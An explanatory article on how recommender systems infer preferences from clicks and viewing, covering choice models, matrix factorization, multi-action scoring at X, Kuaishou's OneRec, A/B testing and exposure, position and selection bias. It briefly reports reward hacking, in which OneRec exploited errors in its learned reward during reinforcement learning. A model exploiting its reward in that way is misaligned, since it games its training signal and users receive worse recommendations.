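# How recommender systems learn preferences from choices, and how the data mislead them

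## What does a recommender system observe, and when does a choice count as a preference?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of a platform, such as films on a streaming service, vacancies on a job board or people on a dating app. These platforms hold far more items than anyone could look through, so the software scores the items for each user and puts the highest-scoring ones where the user will look first. Netflix, for example, says in its help pages that it puts the titles it recommends most strongly at the top of the page and at the left end of each row. The scores come from a model trained on records of the user's past behaviour and that of people with similar records.

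A platform can observe that somebody clicked, watched, applied or swiped, but it cannot observe a preference, so its engineers have to decide what each action indicates.

### What a log contains

Platforms rarely publish their logs, but researchers have obtained some. *ContentWise Impressions* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2020) released about four months of records from an unnamed film and television service. *ACM RecSys Challenge 2016* (Abel, Kohlsdorf and Pálovics) described the records that XING, a European careers network similar to LinkedIn, gave to entrants in a recommendation contest. *It takes two to tango* (Topinkova and Diviak, 2025) used records from a Czech dating app for July 2017.

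| | Streaming service (Pérez Maurera and colleagues) | Job board (Abel and colleagues) | Dating app (Topinkova and Diviak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Account number | User number, with career details | User number, gender, age, location |
| Items shown | List of recommended series | List of jobs displayed that week | Absent |
| Order | Row on the screen and place in the row | Position on the screen absent | Absent (the app showed one profile at a time) |
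| Action | Viewing, with the point where it stopped; opening the detail page; purchase; rating | Click, bookmark, reply, deletion | Expression of interest, and whether the other person accepted |
| Time | To the millisecond | Timestamp for the action, week for the display | The month as a whole |

Some of the gaps in the record of what users saw are serious. Topinkova and Diviak know who approached whom but not whose profiles each user had seen, so they cannot tell a rejected profile from one that was never shown. This is partly why they limited their analysis to two cities. The app presented the nearest people, so users in the same city could at least have seen each other's profiles. XING's list of displayed jobs comes with a warning that a listed job may have been outside the visible part of the page. The streaming log is unusually complete, but it omits the rows that the service itself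 added to the same screen.

So the data tend to lack the alternatives to the chosen item. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024) recommends that platforms log the items a user saw and did not choose, and train on them. Amazon's commercial recommendation service already lets customers record, with each action, which items were visible at that moment, according to AWS's *Recording item interaction events with impressions data*.

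Most of what a platform shows draws no reaction. In the streaming log, about 307,000 recommendation lists led to some action and 23.3 million led to none, so roughly one list in 77 drew a response. For the following year's XING contest, *Content-based Neighbor Models for Cold Start in Recommender Systems* (Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen, 2017) reports 314.5 million impressions (single showings of an item to a user), 6.9 million clicks and 117,843 replies to vacancies. Users clicked once for every 46 impressions and replied once for about every 2,700. The impressions covered about 21 million distinct pairs of user and vacancy, so XING showed the same job to the same person about 15 times on average. A user who didn't respond may have disliked the job, never noticed it, or already found work.

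### Implicit and explicit feedback

Almost every action in the table is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the platform records as a sign of preference without asking the user. A star rating or a survey answer is explicit feedback, a judgement that the platform requested. A few actions fall in between, such as when a XING user deletes a vacancy from the list and so expresses a judgement that the site didn't request.

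Platforms rely on implicit feedback mainly because there is so much of it. Explicit feedback takes effort, as Schnabel (2020) points out, and most users do not make that effort. Of the 10,457,810 actions in the streaming log, 9,109 (0.09%) were ratings. The log covers 42,153 accounts, so more than three-quarters of them cannot have rated anything, and a model that learned only from ratings would have no data on those customers. Implicit feedback also stays current. Netflix invites new members to pick a few titles they like, but later viewing supersedes those picks, and recent viewing outweighs older viewing.

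Schnabel notes two drawbacks of implicit signals. They are unavailable when a new user arrives, and people have little control over which of their actions the system will use. Willemsen and a co-author use the term "behaviourism" for building and judging recommender systems by what users do, and argue that designers should also listen to what users say.

Platforms combine users' actions with their stated preferences. Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system* (2025) lists likes, passes, messages and time spent looking at profiles among its signals, along with the age, height and education the user has asked for. Public employment services may hold an even richer mix. The records behind *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) contain clicks, applications and hiring outcomes, as well as what each job seeker declared at registration, including desired occupation, longest acceptable commute and reservation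 wage (the lowest pay they would accept). Even these actions need careful interpretation, because some applications began with a caseworker's suggestion or an approach by the firm.

A system's designers must also decide how much each action counts. The organisers of the 2017 XING contest gave a recommendation 1 point if it led to a click, 5 for a bookmark or reply, 20 if a recruiter showed interest in the candidate, and minus 10 if the user's only response was to delete it. They doubled the points for users with paid accounts, so the scale mixed evidence of interest with XING's commercial priorities. The winners, Volkovs and colleagues, counted impressions as "positive", along with clicks and replies, because the data were so sparse. *Photos Are All You Need for Reciprocal Recommendation in Online Dating* (2021) treats a like as a preference and an unreturned like as a dislike, although the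 recipient may have stopped using the service. Such rules may work well enough for prediction, but they are still assumptions about what people meant.

Explicit feedback is also an imperfect measure of preference. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reviews evidence that ratings change with the wording of the question, the rater's mood, the reference points on the page and the delay between watching a film and rating it. A person may therefore give the same film four stars tonight and three next month.

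### Three meanings of "preference"

Suppose a woman opens a crime series at eleven at night and watches four episodes. In one common use of the word, this behaviour is her preference, because she chose the series over everything else on the screen. The next morning she may say she would rather have stopped after one. That is a preference in a reflective sense, the choice she would make with time to think and with her other aims in view. Whether the evening was good for her is a separate question, since she may have needed the distraction more than the sleep and be wrong to regret it.

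People often confuse what someone enjoys or benefits from with what they are likely to do. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the term "preference" "unconscionably vague". Netflix and Meta each move from enjoyment or benefit to behaviour within a single page. Netflix writes on its help page that it estimates how likely a member is to enjoy a title, and later that it predicts what the member is most likely to watch. Meta writes that it wants to show people content they find valuable, and that it selects the content they are most likely to engage with.

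Research papers use different senses of preference. *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (2015) treats the record of whom a user contacts as the user's "actual" dating preference, which may differ from the stated one. *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems* instead aims for choices that people will ultimately be satisfied with, which is close to the reflective sense. Ashton and Franklin add meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. Their example of a guilty pleasure is a film that someone enjoys while wishing they didn't, and a viewing log would record only the enjoyment.

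The word "utility" is ambiguous in the same way. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) starts with an idealised system in which the predicted match between a user and an item is the item's utility to the user. It then lists reasons why this does not hold, including that users benefit from a long history with the service rather than from a single item.

How much the senses of preference differ in practice is an empirical question, but there are familiar reasons why they might. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that a person may be uninformed, coerced or addicted, may have lowered their expectations, or may want something that is not on offer. For example, a job seeker who applies only for warehouse work may want that work, or may have given up on anything else.

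### When a choice reveals a ranking

Economists' standard method for inferring preferences from actions is called revealed preference, which Ashton and Franklin trace to a 1938 article by Paul Samuelson. If a person takes one option when another was available, economists infer that she ranks the first at least as high. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the example of shoppers who say they want a town centre with independent bookshops and then order their books online.

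The inference holds only under conditions, and each of them can fail on a platform:

- The other option was available and the person noticed it. Somebody who never scrolled to the second row has revealed nothing about the films there.
- The person understood the options. A misleading picture can win a click for a film that the viewer abandons after five minutes.
- The person actually chose. An episode that starts automatically is no evidence of choice, and an application that a caseworker proposed is weak evidence.
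- One person with one stable ranking made all the choices. Pérez Maurera and colleagues warn that a streaming account may serve a whole family.
- The choices are consistent. If she takes film A when B is available on Monday, and B when A is available on Tuesday, no single strict ranking fits both evenings.

Even when all of these hold, a single choice shows only that she preferred the chosen film to the other options present. It does not show how much she preferred it, or whether she would have preferred a film that the service does not carry.

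### The logit choice model

Real people break the consistency condition constantly, so researchers use choice models, which replace a fixed ranking with probabilities. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) sets out the usual construction. Each option has a stable utility, to which the model adds a random error that stands for everything unpredictable about the occasion. The person takes the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the multinomial logit model:

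P(option i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the utility of option i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the options the person had, including i. Utility in this formula is a number inferred from choices. It summarises what people tend to pick, so an option can have high utility without benefiting them.

Suppose a logit model describes a viewer who can choose film A, with utility 1, film B, with utility 0, or nothing, also with utility 0. The exponentials of these utilities are 2.72, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 4.72, gives probabilities of about 58% for A, 21% for B and 21% for nothing. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) uses a logit model with a "no choice" option of this kind, which matters because so many visits end without a click. The probabilities depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding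 10 to all three would not change them, and setting the utility of "nothing" to zero is just a convenient starting point.

The percentages depend on what else was on the screen. Suppose the platform removes film B, or adds a film C with the same utility as A:

| Options the person saw | A | B | C | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, nothing | 58% | 21% | – | 21% |
| A, nothing | 73% | – | – | 27% |
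| A, B, C, nothing | 37% | 13% | 37% | 13% |

The viewer likes A the same amount in every row, but A's share ranges from 37% to 73%. A platform that compared raw viewing counts would wrongly conclude that A had become more or less attractive.

The ratio between any two options does stay fixed, so viewers pick A 2.72 times as often as B whenever both are present. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is the model's best-known weakness. If C were a slightly longer cut of A, it would probably take viewers mostly from A, but under the formula it takes the same proportion from every option. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) points to other models that relax the assumption. It is less clear whether they help against the errors in recommendation data. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* compared several choice models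 and found no significant difference between them, though the data set may have been too small to show one.

### Bias, noise and unfairness

The model also lets us infer utilities from choices. If 1,000 people choose among A, B and "nothing", about 576 will choose A, 212 will choose B and 212 will choose "nothing". The natural logarithm of 576/212 is about 1, which recovers the utility of A.

Suppose that only half of the 1,000 people saw film B, and that the log does not record this. About 654 people watch A, 106 watch B and 240 watch nothing. An analyst who assumes that everybody saw both films will still estimate a utility of 1 for A, but will estimate about −0.8 for B, whose true utility is 0. With a million people, the estimate for B would still be about −0.8.

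This is bias, a systematic gap between the data, or an estimate based on them, and the quantity somebody wants to know. Random noise, by contrast, has no consistent direction and tends to average out. A viewer who taps the wrong film by accident adds noise, but with enough viewers these slips largely cancel. More data of the same kind will not remove a bias, and may make people more confident in the wrong number.

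Whether a defect counts as noise or bias depends on what one is trying to measure. Pérez Maurera and colleagues removed users whose viewing records were faulty, for instance because old software always reported that they had watched nothing of a film. If such faults had occurred at random, they would have made comparisons between films less precise. But if the old software ran mainly on older televisions, the films their owners like would look systematically worse. Similarly, a click count that records clicks accurately may still be a badly biased measure of benefit.

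Topinkova and Diviak use the term "algorithmic confounding" for patterns that come from a platform's design. The Czech app they studied showed each user the nearest people, so its records would show users approaching people who live nearby, whether or not those users cared about distance.

Bias in this statistical sense also differs from unfair treatment of groups, which is what the word often means in public debate. A job board could estimate perfectly which vacancies women and men click on and still treat women unfairly by showing them the lower-paid ones. If a film loses views because it sits at the bottom of the page, the data on it are biased even if no group of people is worse off. Both problems can occur together, as when a job board rarely shows engineering jobs to women and then treats the missing clicks as lack of interest.

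## How are clicks and viewing turned into a ranking?

A recommender system has to reduce millions of items to one short list while the user waits. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with 400 million daily users, gets more than 400,000 requests a second and has less than half a second to answer each, according to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). A model that weighs each video carefully would be far too slow to run on all of them. Most large platforms therefore work in stages, in which cheap calculations discard nearly everything and an expensive model orders what is left:

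1. The platform collects its logs and turns them into training examples, each of which links a user and an item to what the user did.
2. It trains a model that represents users and items as lists of numbers, so that a simple calculation shows how well a user and an item match.
3. When somebody opens the app, a fast search over these numbers picks some hundreds of candidates, or a couple of thousand.
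4. A slower model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate.
5. A formula combines these predictions into one score.
6. The platform sorts the candidates by score, removes any it does not want to show, and displays the top of the list.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its main feed, so outsiders can follow these steps in unusual detail. The 2023 version gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts for each request, about half of them from accounts the user followed (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). The 2025 version gathered about 1,700 (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). The version that X (2026) documented in May still combines posts from followed accounts with posts that a search finds elsewhere on the network. Before the main model scores the posts, filters remove duplicates, old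 posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. After the ranking, another filter removes spam and violent material.

The details vary by service. A Netflix homepage needs one ranking for the rows and another for the titles within each row, as Feng (2025) explains in the talk *One model to rule recommendations*.

### Matrix factorization

The second step relies on the fact that people who agreed about films in the past tend to agree about other films, so one person's record helps predict another's choices. Methods that use this are called collaborative filtering. *Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides them into two families. Memory-based methods find the users whose records most resemble a given viewer's and recommend what those users liked. This works well on a small scale, but with millions of users the comparisons become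 slow, and most pairs of users have too few items in common to be compared reliably. Model-based methods first compress all the records into a smaller set of numbers.

The classic model-based method is matrix factorization, which became widely known after Simon Funk described it in a 2006 blog post about the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and ratings in the few cells where users gave one. Matrix factorization approximates this table with a short list of numbers, called a vector, for each user and each film. The predicted score is the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

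score(u, i) = pᵤ · qᵢ = pᵤ₁qᵢ₁ + pᵤ₂qᵢ₂ + … + pᵤₖqᵢₖ

Here pᵤ is the vector of user u, qᵢ is the vector of film i, and k, which the engineers choose, is the number of entries in each vector.

Suppose k is 2 and a user has the vector (0.9, 0.2). Film A has the vector (1.0, 0.1) and film B has (0.2, 1.0). Film A scores 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92, and film B scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.38, so the system ranks A first. Nobody decides that the first number measures a taste for thrillers or the second a taste for romance. Training finds whatever numbers best reproduce the table, and they may not correspond to anything that has a name.

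Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

Σ (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ (Σ ‖pᵤ‖² + Σ ‖qᵢ‖²)

The first sum adds up the squared errors over the recorded ratings rᵤᵢ. The second part penalises large entries to keep the model from building an extreme profile from two or three ratings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the user in the example watches film B, and the engineers record this as a 1. The prediction of 0.38 was too low by 0.62. One step of a common training procedure moves each of the two vectors a little in the direction of the other, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving the penalty aside, the user's vector becomes about (0.91, 0.26) and film B's becomes about (0.26, 1.01). The user's score for B rises from 0.38 to 0.50, and her score for film A rises from 0.92 to 0.94. Because B's vector has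 moved, other users' scores for B also change, which slightly alters what they will see.

### Items without a click

Funk's method suits star ratings because low ratings show what people dislike. Viewing logs usually don't show this. A model trained only on watched films, each recorded as 1, could make no errors by predicting 1 for every user and film, but those predictions would be useless for ranking. So the model also has to learn from the films each user didn't watch, and two proposals from the late 2000s shaped how researchers did this.

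Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, worked with records of television viewing. They filled every blank with a zero but gave the zeros little weight. Their method minimises

Σ cᵤᵢ (yᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)², where cᵤᵢ = 1 + α rᵤᵢ

plus the same kind of penalty as before. The sum now runs over every pair of user and programme. The target yᵤᵢ is 1 if the user watched the programme and 0 otherwise, and rᵤᵢ is how much she watched, with one complete viewing counting as 1. The weight cᵤᵢ is the confidence in the target. Repeated viewing raises the confidence that she likes the programme and leaves the target itself at 1.

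With α at 40, a value that worked well in the paper's experiments, one complete viewing has 41 times the weight of a blank. With the earlier score of 0.38 for film B, the error adds 0.38² ≈ 0.14 to the total if the user has not watched B, and 41 × 0.62² ≈ 15.8 if she has watched it once. Training therefore concentrates on fitting the viewings, while the many blanks together keep the other scores low. The method treats a blank as the same weak evidence against a programme whether she ignored it fifty times or never had a chance to see it.

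Rendle and colleagues (2009), in *BPR*, short for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, trained on comparisons instead. Their procedure picks a film i that the user chose and a film j that she did not, and adjusts the vectors to increase

ln σ(score(u, i) − score(u, j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that she prefers i to j. If she watched A and not B, the difference is 0.92 − 0.38 = 0.54, and σ gives about 63%. Training would then widen the gap. The logit choice model uses the same formula for two options, but it describes a choice in which both were available, while pairwise ranking often draws j from the whole catalogue.

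Pairwise ranking assumes no order between two films that the user has not watched, which is more cautious than setting both to zero. But it assumes that she prefers every film she chose to every film she did not, including those the service never showed her. Later methods try to correct for this by accounting for the probability that she saw each film listed.

The large platforms have since moved to neural networks, but parts of these older methods survive. To find posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, X uses one network to turn the user's details and history into a vector and another to turn each post into a vector. It then searches for the posts whose vectors have the largest dot products with the user's vector. The search is fast because post vectors don't depend on who opens the app, so X can calculate them in advance.

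### Sequence models

Basic matrix factorization ignores the order of a user's actions, so somebody who has just switched from thrillers to documentaries gets the same vector as somebody who has switched from documentaries to thrillers. A sequence model computes the user's current state from her past actions in the order they happened.

A simplified version takes a weighted average of the vectors of the films she has watched, with more weight on recent ones. Suppose the latest film has a weight of 0.7 and the one before it 0.3. If she watched A and then B, her state is 0.3 × (1.0, 0.1) + 0.7 × (0.2, 1.0) = (0.44, 0.73). The same dot product as before gives a score of 0.51 for films like A and 0.82 for films like B. If she watched them in the opposite order, her state is (0.76, 0.37), and films like A score 0.80 while films like B score 0.52.

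Real models learn the weights from data, and the weights depend on what the items are as well as how recent they are. Many of these models are now transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They learn to predict a person's next action from the earlier ones, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. This lets a platform respond to a new interest within minutes. It also makes the ranking more sensitive to brief unusual activity, such as a visiting child using the account for an evening.

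X now ranks posts with a transformer adapted from Grok, its language model, and has removed the hand-built descriptions of users and posts that earlier versions relied on. At Netflix, according to Feng, a central foundation model learns from members' interaction histories, and the company reuses the model's representations in other ranking models and in specialised applications. Meta (2025) describes a similar arrangement for advertising, in which the company trains one very large model on thousands of processors and transfers what it has learned to other models. Sanjabi and Firooz (2025), who work at LinkedIn, give a practical reason for this kind of consolidation in *360Brew*. They write that ranking systems often contain thousands of predictive models, which take a lot of work to maintain.

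### One score from several predicted actions

A post that gets many likes may get few replies, and a video that people finish may be one they never share. Platforms therefore predict several actions separately. X's current model produces 15 probabilities for each post, including the chances that the user will like it, reply, repost it, watch the video, follow the author, block the author or report the post. The score is a weighted sum:

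score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. Under the 2023 weights that Li and Gao quote, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the reply to 5.0. Here is what such a cut could do to two invented posts if the other two weights stayed the same:

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of repost | Chance of reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
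|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.305 | 0.220 |
| Political argument | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.435 | 0.180 |

The user and the predictions are the same in both cases, but the political argument comes first under the old weight and the photo under the new one. As Li and Gao point out, the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of how much each action is worth. The platform would still have to choose the weights even if it could predict every action perfectly.

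Adding up the actions also makes them interchangeable. Under the 2023 weights, an increase of 27 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like could make up for a decrease of one percentage point in the predicted chance of a reply. Li and Gao argue that this helps posts from unreliable sources, because such posts tend to attract quick reactions. They simulated the feed with data from the 2024 US election and found that changing the weights did little to reduce these posts' advantage, or even increased it. It worked better to lower a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations, and this caused no loss of engagement in the simulation. Nobody has shown that real users would respond in the same way, and the rule assumes that a reply is a sign of thought, which is not true of many angry replies.

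The *OneRec Technical Report* objects that engineers have to tune such weights by hand and that the weights are the same for every user. Kuaishou replaced the sum with a neural network that produces a single "P-Score" for each user and video. During training, the network compares this one number with the records of all the actions, and engineers still set a weight for the error on each. For the training formula that Kuaishou published, one can work out which P-Score gives the smallest expected error:

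P-Score = Σ wₐ P(a) / Σ wₐ

This is a weighted average of the action probabilities, with the sums taken over the actions a. The probabilities differ from person to person, but if the weights are the same for everyone, the network's ideal output ranks videos in the same order as a weighted sum would. The judgement about what each action is worth is now part of the training, where it is harder to see.

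X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, unlike the choice models in the previous section. This keeps the score stable and lets X store it for reuse. X then accounts for the other posts in a limited way, by lowering the scores of repeated posts from the same author. Ranking is more complicated for a dating app because it has to combine the likely interest of two people.

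Outsiders cannot reproduce X's actual rankings even with its published code. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. For example, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it, but X can change that number in the running system without changing the code.

### Kuaishou's OneRec

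The separate models in a pipeline can work against each other. The ranking model can only order what the search has found, and engineers may have trained the two for different purposes. The *OneRec Technical Report* says that Kuaishou's pipeline had hundreds of goals, and that more than half of the resources for serving recommendations went to communication and storage. In 2025, the company introduced OneRec, a generative recommender that produces the codes of recommended videos one after another, the way a language model produces text.

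A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, but Kuaishou has billions of videos and gets more every day. OneRec therefore describes each video with three code numbers that run from coarse to fine. Each number has 8,192 possible values, which gives about 550 billion combinations. Kuaishou trains the coding system to give similar codes to videos that appeal to the same users. The codes come from the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five of its frames, so a new video has a meaningful code before anybody has watched it, unlike in matrix factorization.

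OneRec takes in basic details about the user, her latest 20 videos, 256 videos that she responded to strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. It then predicts the three codes of a video that would suit her. In the first phase of training, the correct answers are videos that Kuaishou showed to users, which the older recommender had chosen. The OneRec team acknowledge that a model trained only this way cannot get past the older system's limits.

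The second phase uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. For 1% of the users in the training data, OneRec proposes 512 videos each, and the P-Score network rates them. Training makes the videos that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. OneRec can therefore learn about videos that the old system never showed the user. But the user does not watch these 512 videos, so the reward is the P-Score network's prediction of her behaviour, which it learned from the logs.

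After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that OneRec generated belonged to no existing video. Adding a reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%. A model can also exploit errors in the reward without really improving, which is called reward hacking. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason to train on users' actual responses as well. OneRec-V2 also adjusts watch time for video length, since people can spend longer on a long video without liking it more.

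*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) presents OneRec as a replacement for the whole series of stages, but the later evidence is more mixed. In Kuaishou's main test, the version with the best results still had a separate scoring step, in which the reward model selected from the videos that OneRec generated. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that at Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, the generative model supplied the candidates behind 57% of impressions, but ranking and re-ranking stages still followed it.

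### Offline tests on old clicks

Engineers usually try a new model on old data first, because this takes few resources and cannot annoy users. They hide part of the log, often the most recent part, and train the model on the rest. Then they check how highly it ranks the items that users went on to choose. Recall at 10, a common measure, is the share of the hidden items that appear in the model's top ten. NDCG, another measure, gives more credit for a higher position. If only one film is hidden, its score is 1 / log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth.

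Recommender models are still far from perfect prediction. Li and colleagues collected published results for one version of MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. The best recall at 10 was 0.21, and the same model reached 0.47 at 50. Their table also shows how much results depend on the set-up. One paper reported an NDCG of 0.23 for the top ten from a model called LightGCN, and another reported 0.25. The second paper's own new model scored 0.27, so its advantage over LightGCN was no larger than the gap between the two LightGCN scores.

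Such problems are widespread in the research literature. Bekavac and Mayer cite a study that managed to reproduce 12 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and found that simple older methods beat 11 of them. They also cite work showing that researchers copied flawed test procedures from one paper to the next.

But even a carefully run offline test only measures how well a model predicts the behaviour in the log. Suppose the old system showed a viewer 20 films, and she watched a thriller. A new model that ranks the thriller first gets the top score. Another model's first choice is a documentary she would have enjoyed much more, but the old system never showed it to her, so the log has no record of her watching it and the model gets no credit. The test therefore favours models that resemble the old system.

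An offline test also gives full credit for a film that the viewer would have found by herself, although recommending it to her achieves very little. The test treats the hidden clicks as correct answers, so if misleading pictures attract clicks, a model that has learned to promote such pictures will score well.

### Online tests on live users

Platforms run a randomized comparison, or A/B test, to find out how a model changes behaviour. Software randomly assigns users or devices to the new system or the current one, and both groups use the service over the same days. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in behaviour too large for chance to explain is evidence that the new system caused it. Users in the new system's group see the new model's choices, so they have a chance to watch the documentary in the example.

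*Multi-Decoder OneRec* reports a seven-day test in Brazil that randomly assigned 7.32% of devices to a version with additional components for watch time, sharing and new videos, and 14.64% to the earlier version. Time spent in the app rose by 0.37% per device, and the number of devices that left comments rose by 0.52%. Because the test assigned devices rather than people, someone with two phones could have been in both groups.

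Kuaishou reported the results of its own main test of OneRec, which lasted a week with 5% of traffic in the experimental group. In the main app, the generative model alone left time spent almost unchanged (+0.01%), while likes fell by 2.0% and new follows by 2.9%. The team describe this as matching the old system, which is fair for time spent but overstates the results on the other measures. When the reward model selected from the generative model's output, time spent rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.4%. For a person who uses the app for an hour a day, 0.54% is about 19 seconds. Kuaishou can detect such small changes because its test groups are very large, and it regards a change of 0.1% as statistically significant.

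The same report compares offline and online results for two versions of the model, each used as the source of the videos for reinforcement learning. Switching from one to the other raised the predicted viewing rate by 5.6%, but raised the time real users spent by only about 0.04%. The team attribute the small online gain to slight reward hacking, which they trace to a poorly defined reward.

The results of an online test still depend on what the platform measures and for how long. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a later Kuaishou system, describes a ten-day test in part of the app's local-services section and emphasises revenue. A ten-day test cannot show whether people are satisfied with the service six months later.

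Whether a model looks like an improvement can depend on the measure chosen. In the OneRec experiments, a version trained only to raise the predicted viewing rate increased watch time by 6.2% compared with the old system, but reduced the number of videos people viewed by 13.9%. People may have found videos they liked and stayed with them, or the system may simply have favoured longer videos. The team caution that a gain in watch time does not necessarily mean that the recommendations were good.

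## How far do clicks depend on what was shown and where?

A viewer can click on a film only if the service shows it to her and she notices it. Click counts therefore depend on the ranking software and the layout of the screen as well as on the films. To separate these influences, researchers split the probability of a click into factors:

P(click) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(chosen, if noticed)

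Suppose a streaming service puts a comedy on half of its customers' homepages. Of those customers, 80% notice it, and 5% of those who notice it click. The comedy gets clicks from 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 2% of all customers. A documentary appears on only 10% of homepages, in a lower row. Of the customers shown it, 50% notice it, and 20% of those who notice it click, which is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1% of all customers. The comedy gets twice as many clicks, although customers who notice the documentary are four times as likely to click on it.

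The last factor, which we can call the item's appeal, is the one a recommender system needs to rank items by what users want. Like utility in the logit model, appeal describes how users behave rather than how much they benefit from the item.

Many papers merge showing and noticing into a single step called exposure. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) models a click as the product of exposure and relevance, and treats both as unobserved. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Inference for Recommendation* that researchers often view exposure as being like a treatment in a medical trial. The researchers want to know what a user would do if the system made her see the item, including in the many cases where it didn't.

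### Where the errors enter

Exposure bias is the error of assuming that a user didn't want an item when the platform never showed it to them. According to *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), training on raw logs amounts to assuming that the system showed every item to every user.

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so an item's position affects whether they notice it. This position bias is usually described with the position-based click model, in which the chance of noticing an item depends only on its position. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that an item's position can affect its clicks more than its relevance does.

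*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023) explains that exposure bias tends to be the main concern in the search for candidates, because that search draws on the whole catalogue. The ranking model tends to be more vulnerable to position bias, because it learns largely from items that the platform displayed and users ignored.

An item's position can also affect the choice itself. Some users click on the top result because they trust the system to have put the best one there, which researchers call trust bias. The position-based model assumes that an item's appeal is the same wherever it appears, so it doesn't account for trust bias.

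Selection bias is a broader term for the error that arises when the recorded user-item pairs are not a representative sample of all pairs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) complain in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* that papers define it differently. They use it only for ratings, where the data also depend on which items users choose to rate.

### Missing not at random

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Star ratings are usually "missing not at random", because people's opinions of a film affect whether they watch it and whether they rate it.

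Suppose 200 people would give a film five stars and 800 would give it two, so the true average is 2.6. Each fan submits a rating with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The platform then receives 100 fives and 80 twos, which average about 3.7.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) measured this effect on Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio service in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. In August and September 2006, they asked users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same users had chosen to give during normal use. Among the 5,400 users in the main analysis, four- and five-star ratings were several times rarer for the random songs than for the songs users had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, a user had rated the same song on both occasions, and the two ratings agreed well.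 This suggests that people used the scale the same way both times, and that the gap came mainly from which songs they rated.

The survey in the same study supports this explanation. About 65% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Some 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Neutral reactions are therefore the most likely to be missing from the recorded ratings. LaunchCast also let listeners influence which songs it played, so they heard more of what they already liked.

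### Inverse propensity weighting

A pollster who reaches one young person in ten and one pensioner in two can correct the results by counting each young person's answer ten times and each pensioner's answer twice. Inverse propensity weighting does the same with a log of users' actions. The propensity of a user-item pair is the probability that the system showed the user the item, that the user noticed it, or that the log recorded the pair, depending on which error is being corrected. The method divides each recorded action by its pair's propensity, so actions on pairs with low propensities count for more.

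For the film ratings above, this weighting counts the 100 fives as 100 / 0.5 = 200 and the 80 twos as 80 / 0.1 = 800. The weighted average is 2.6, the correct value.

For clicks, suppose a service shows two films 1,000 times each, and film A has the better place:

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability that the user notices it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clicks | 160 | 80 |
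| Raw click rate | 16% | 8% |
| Weight of each click | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 200 | 400 |
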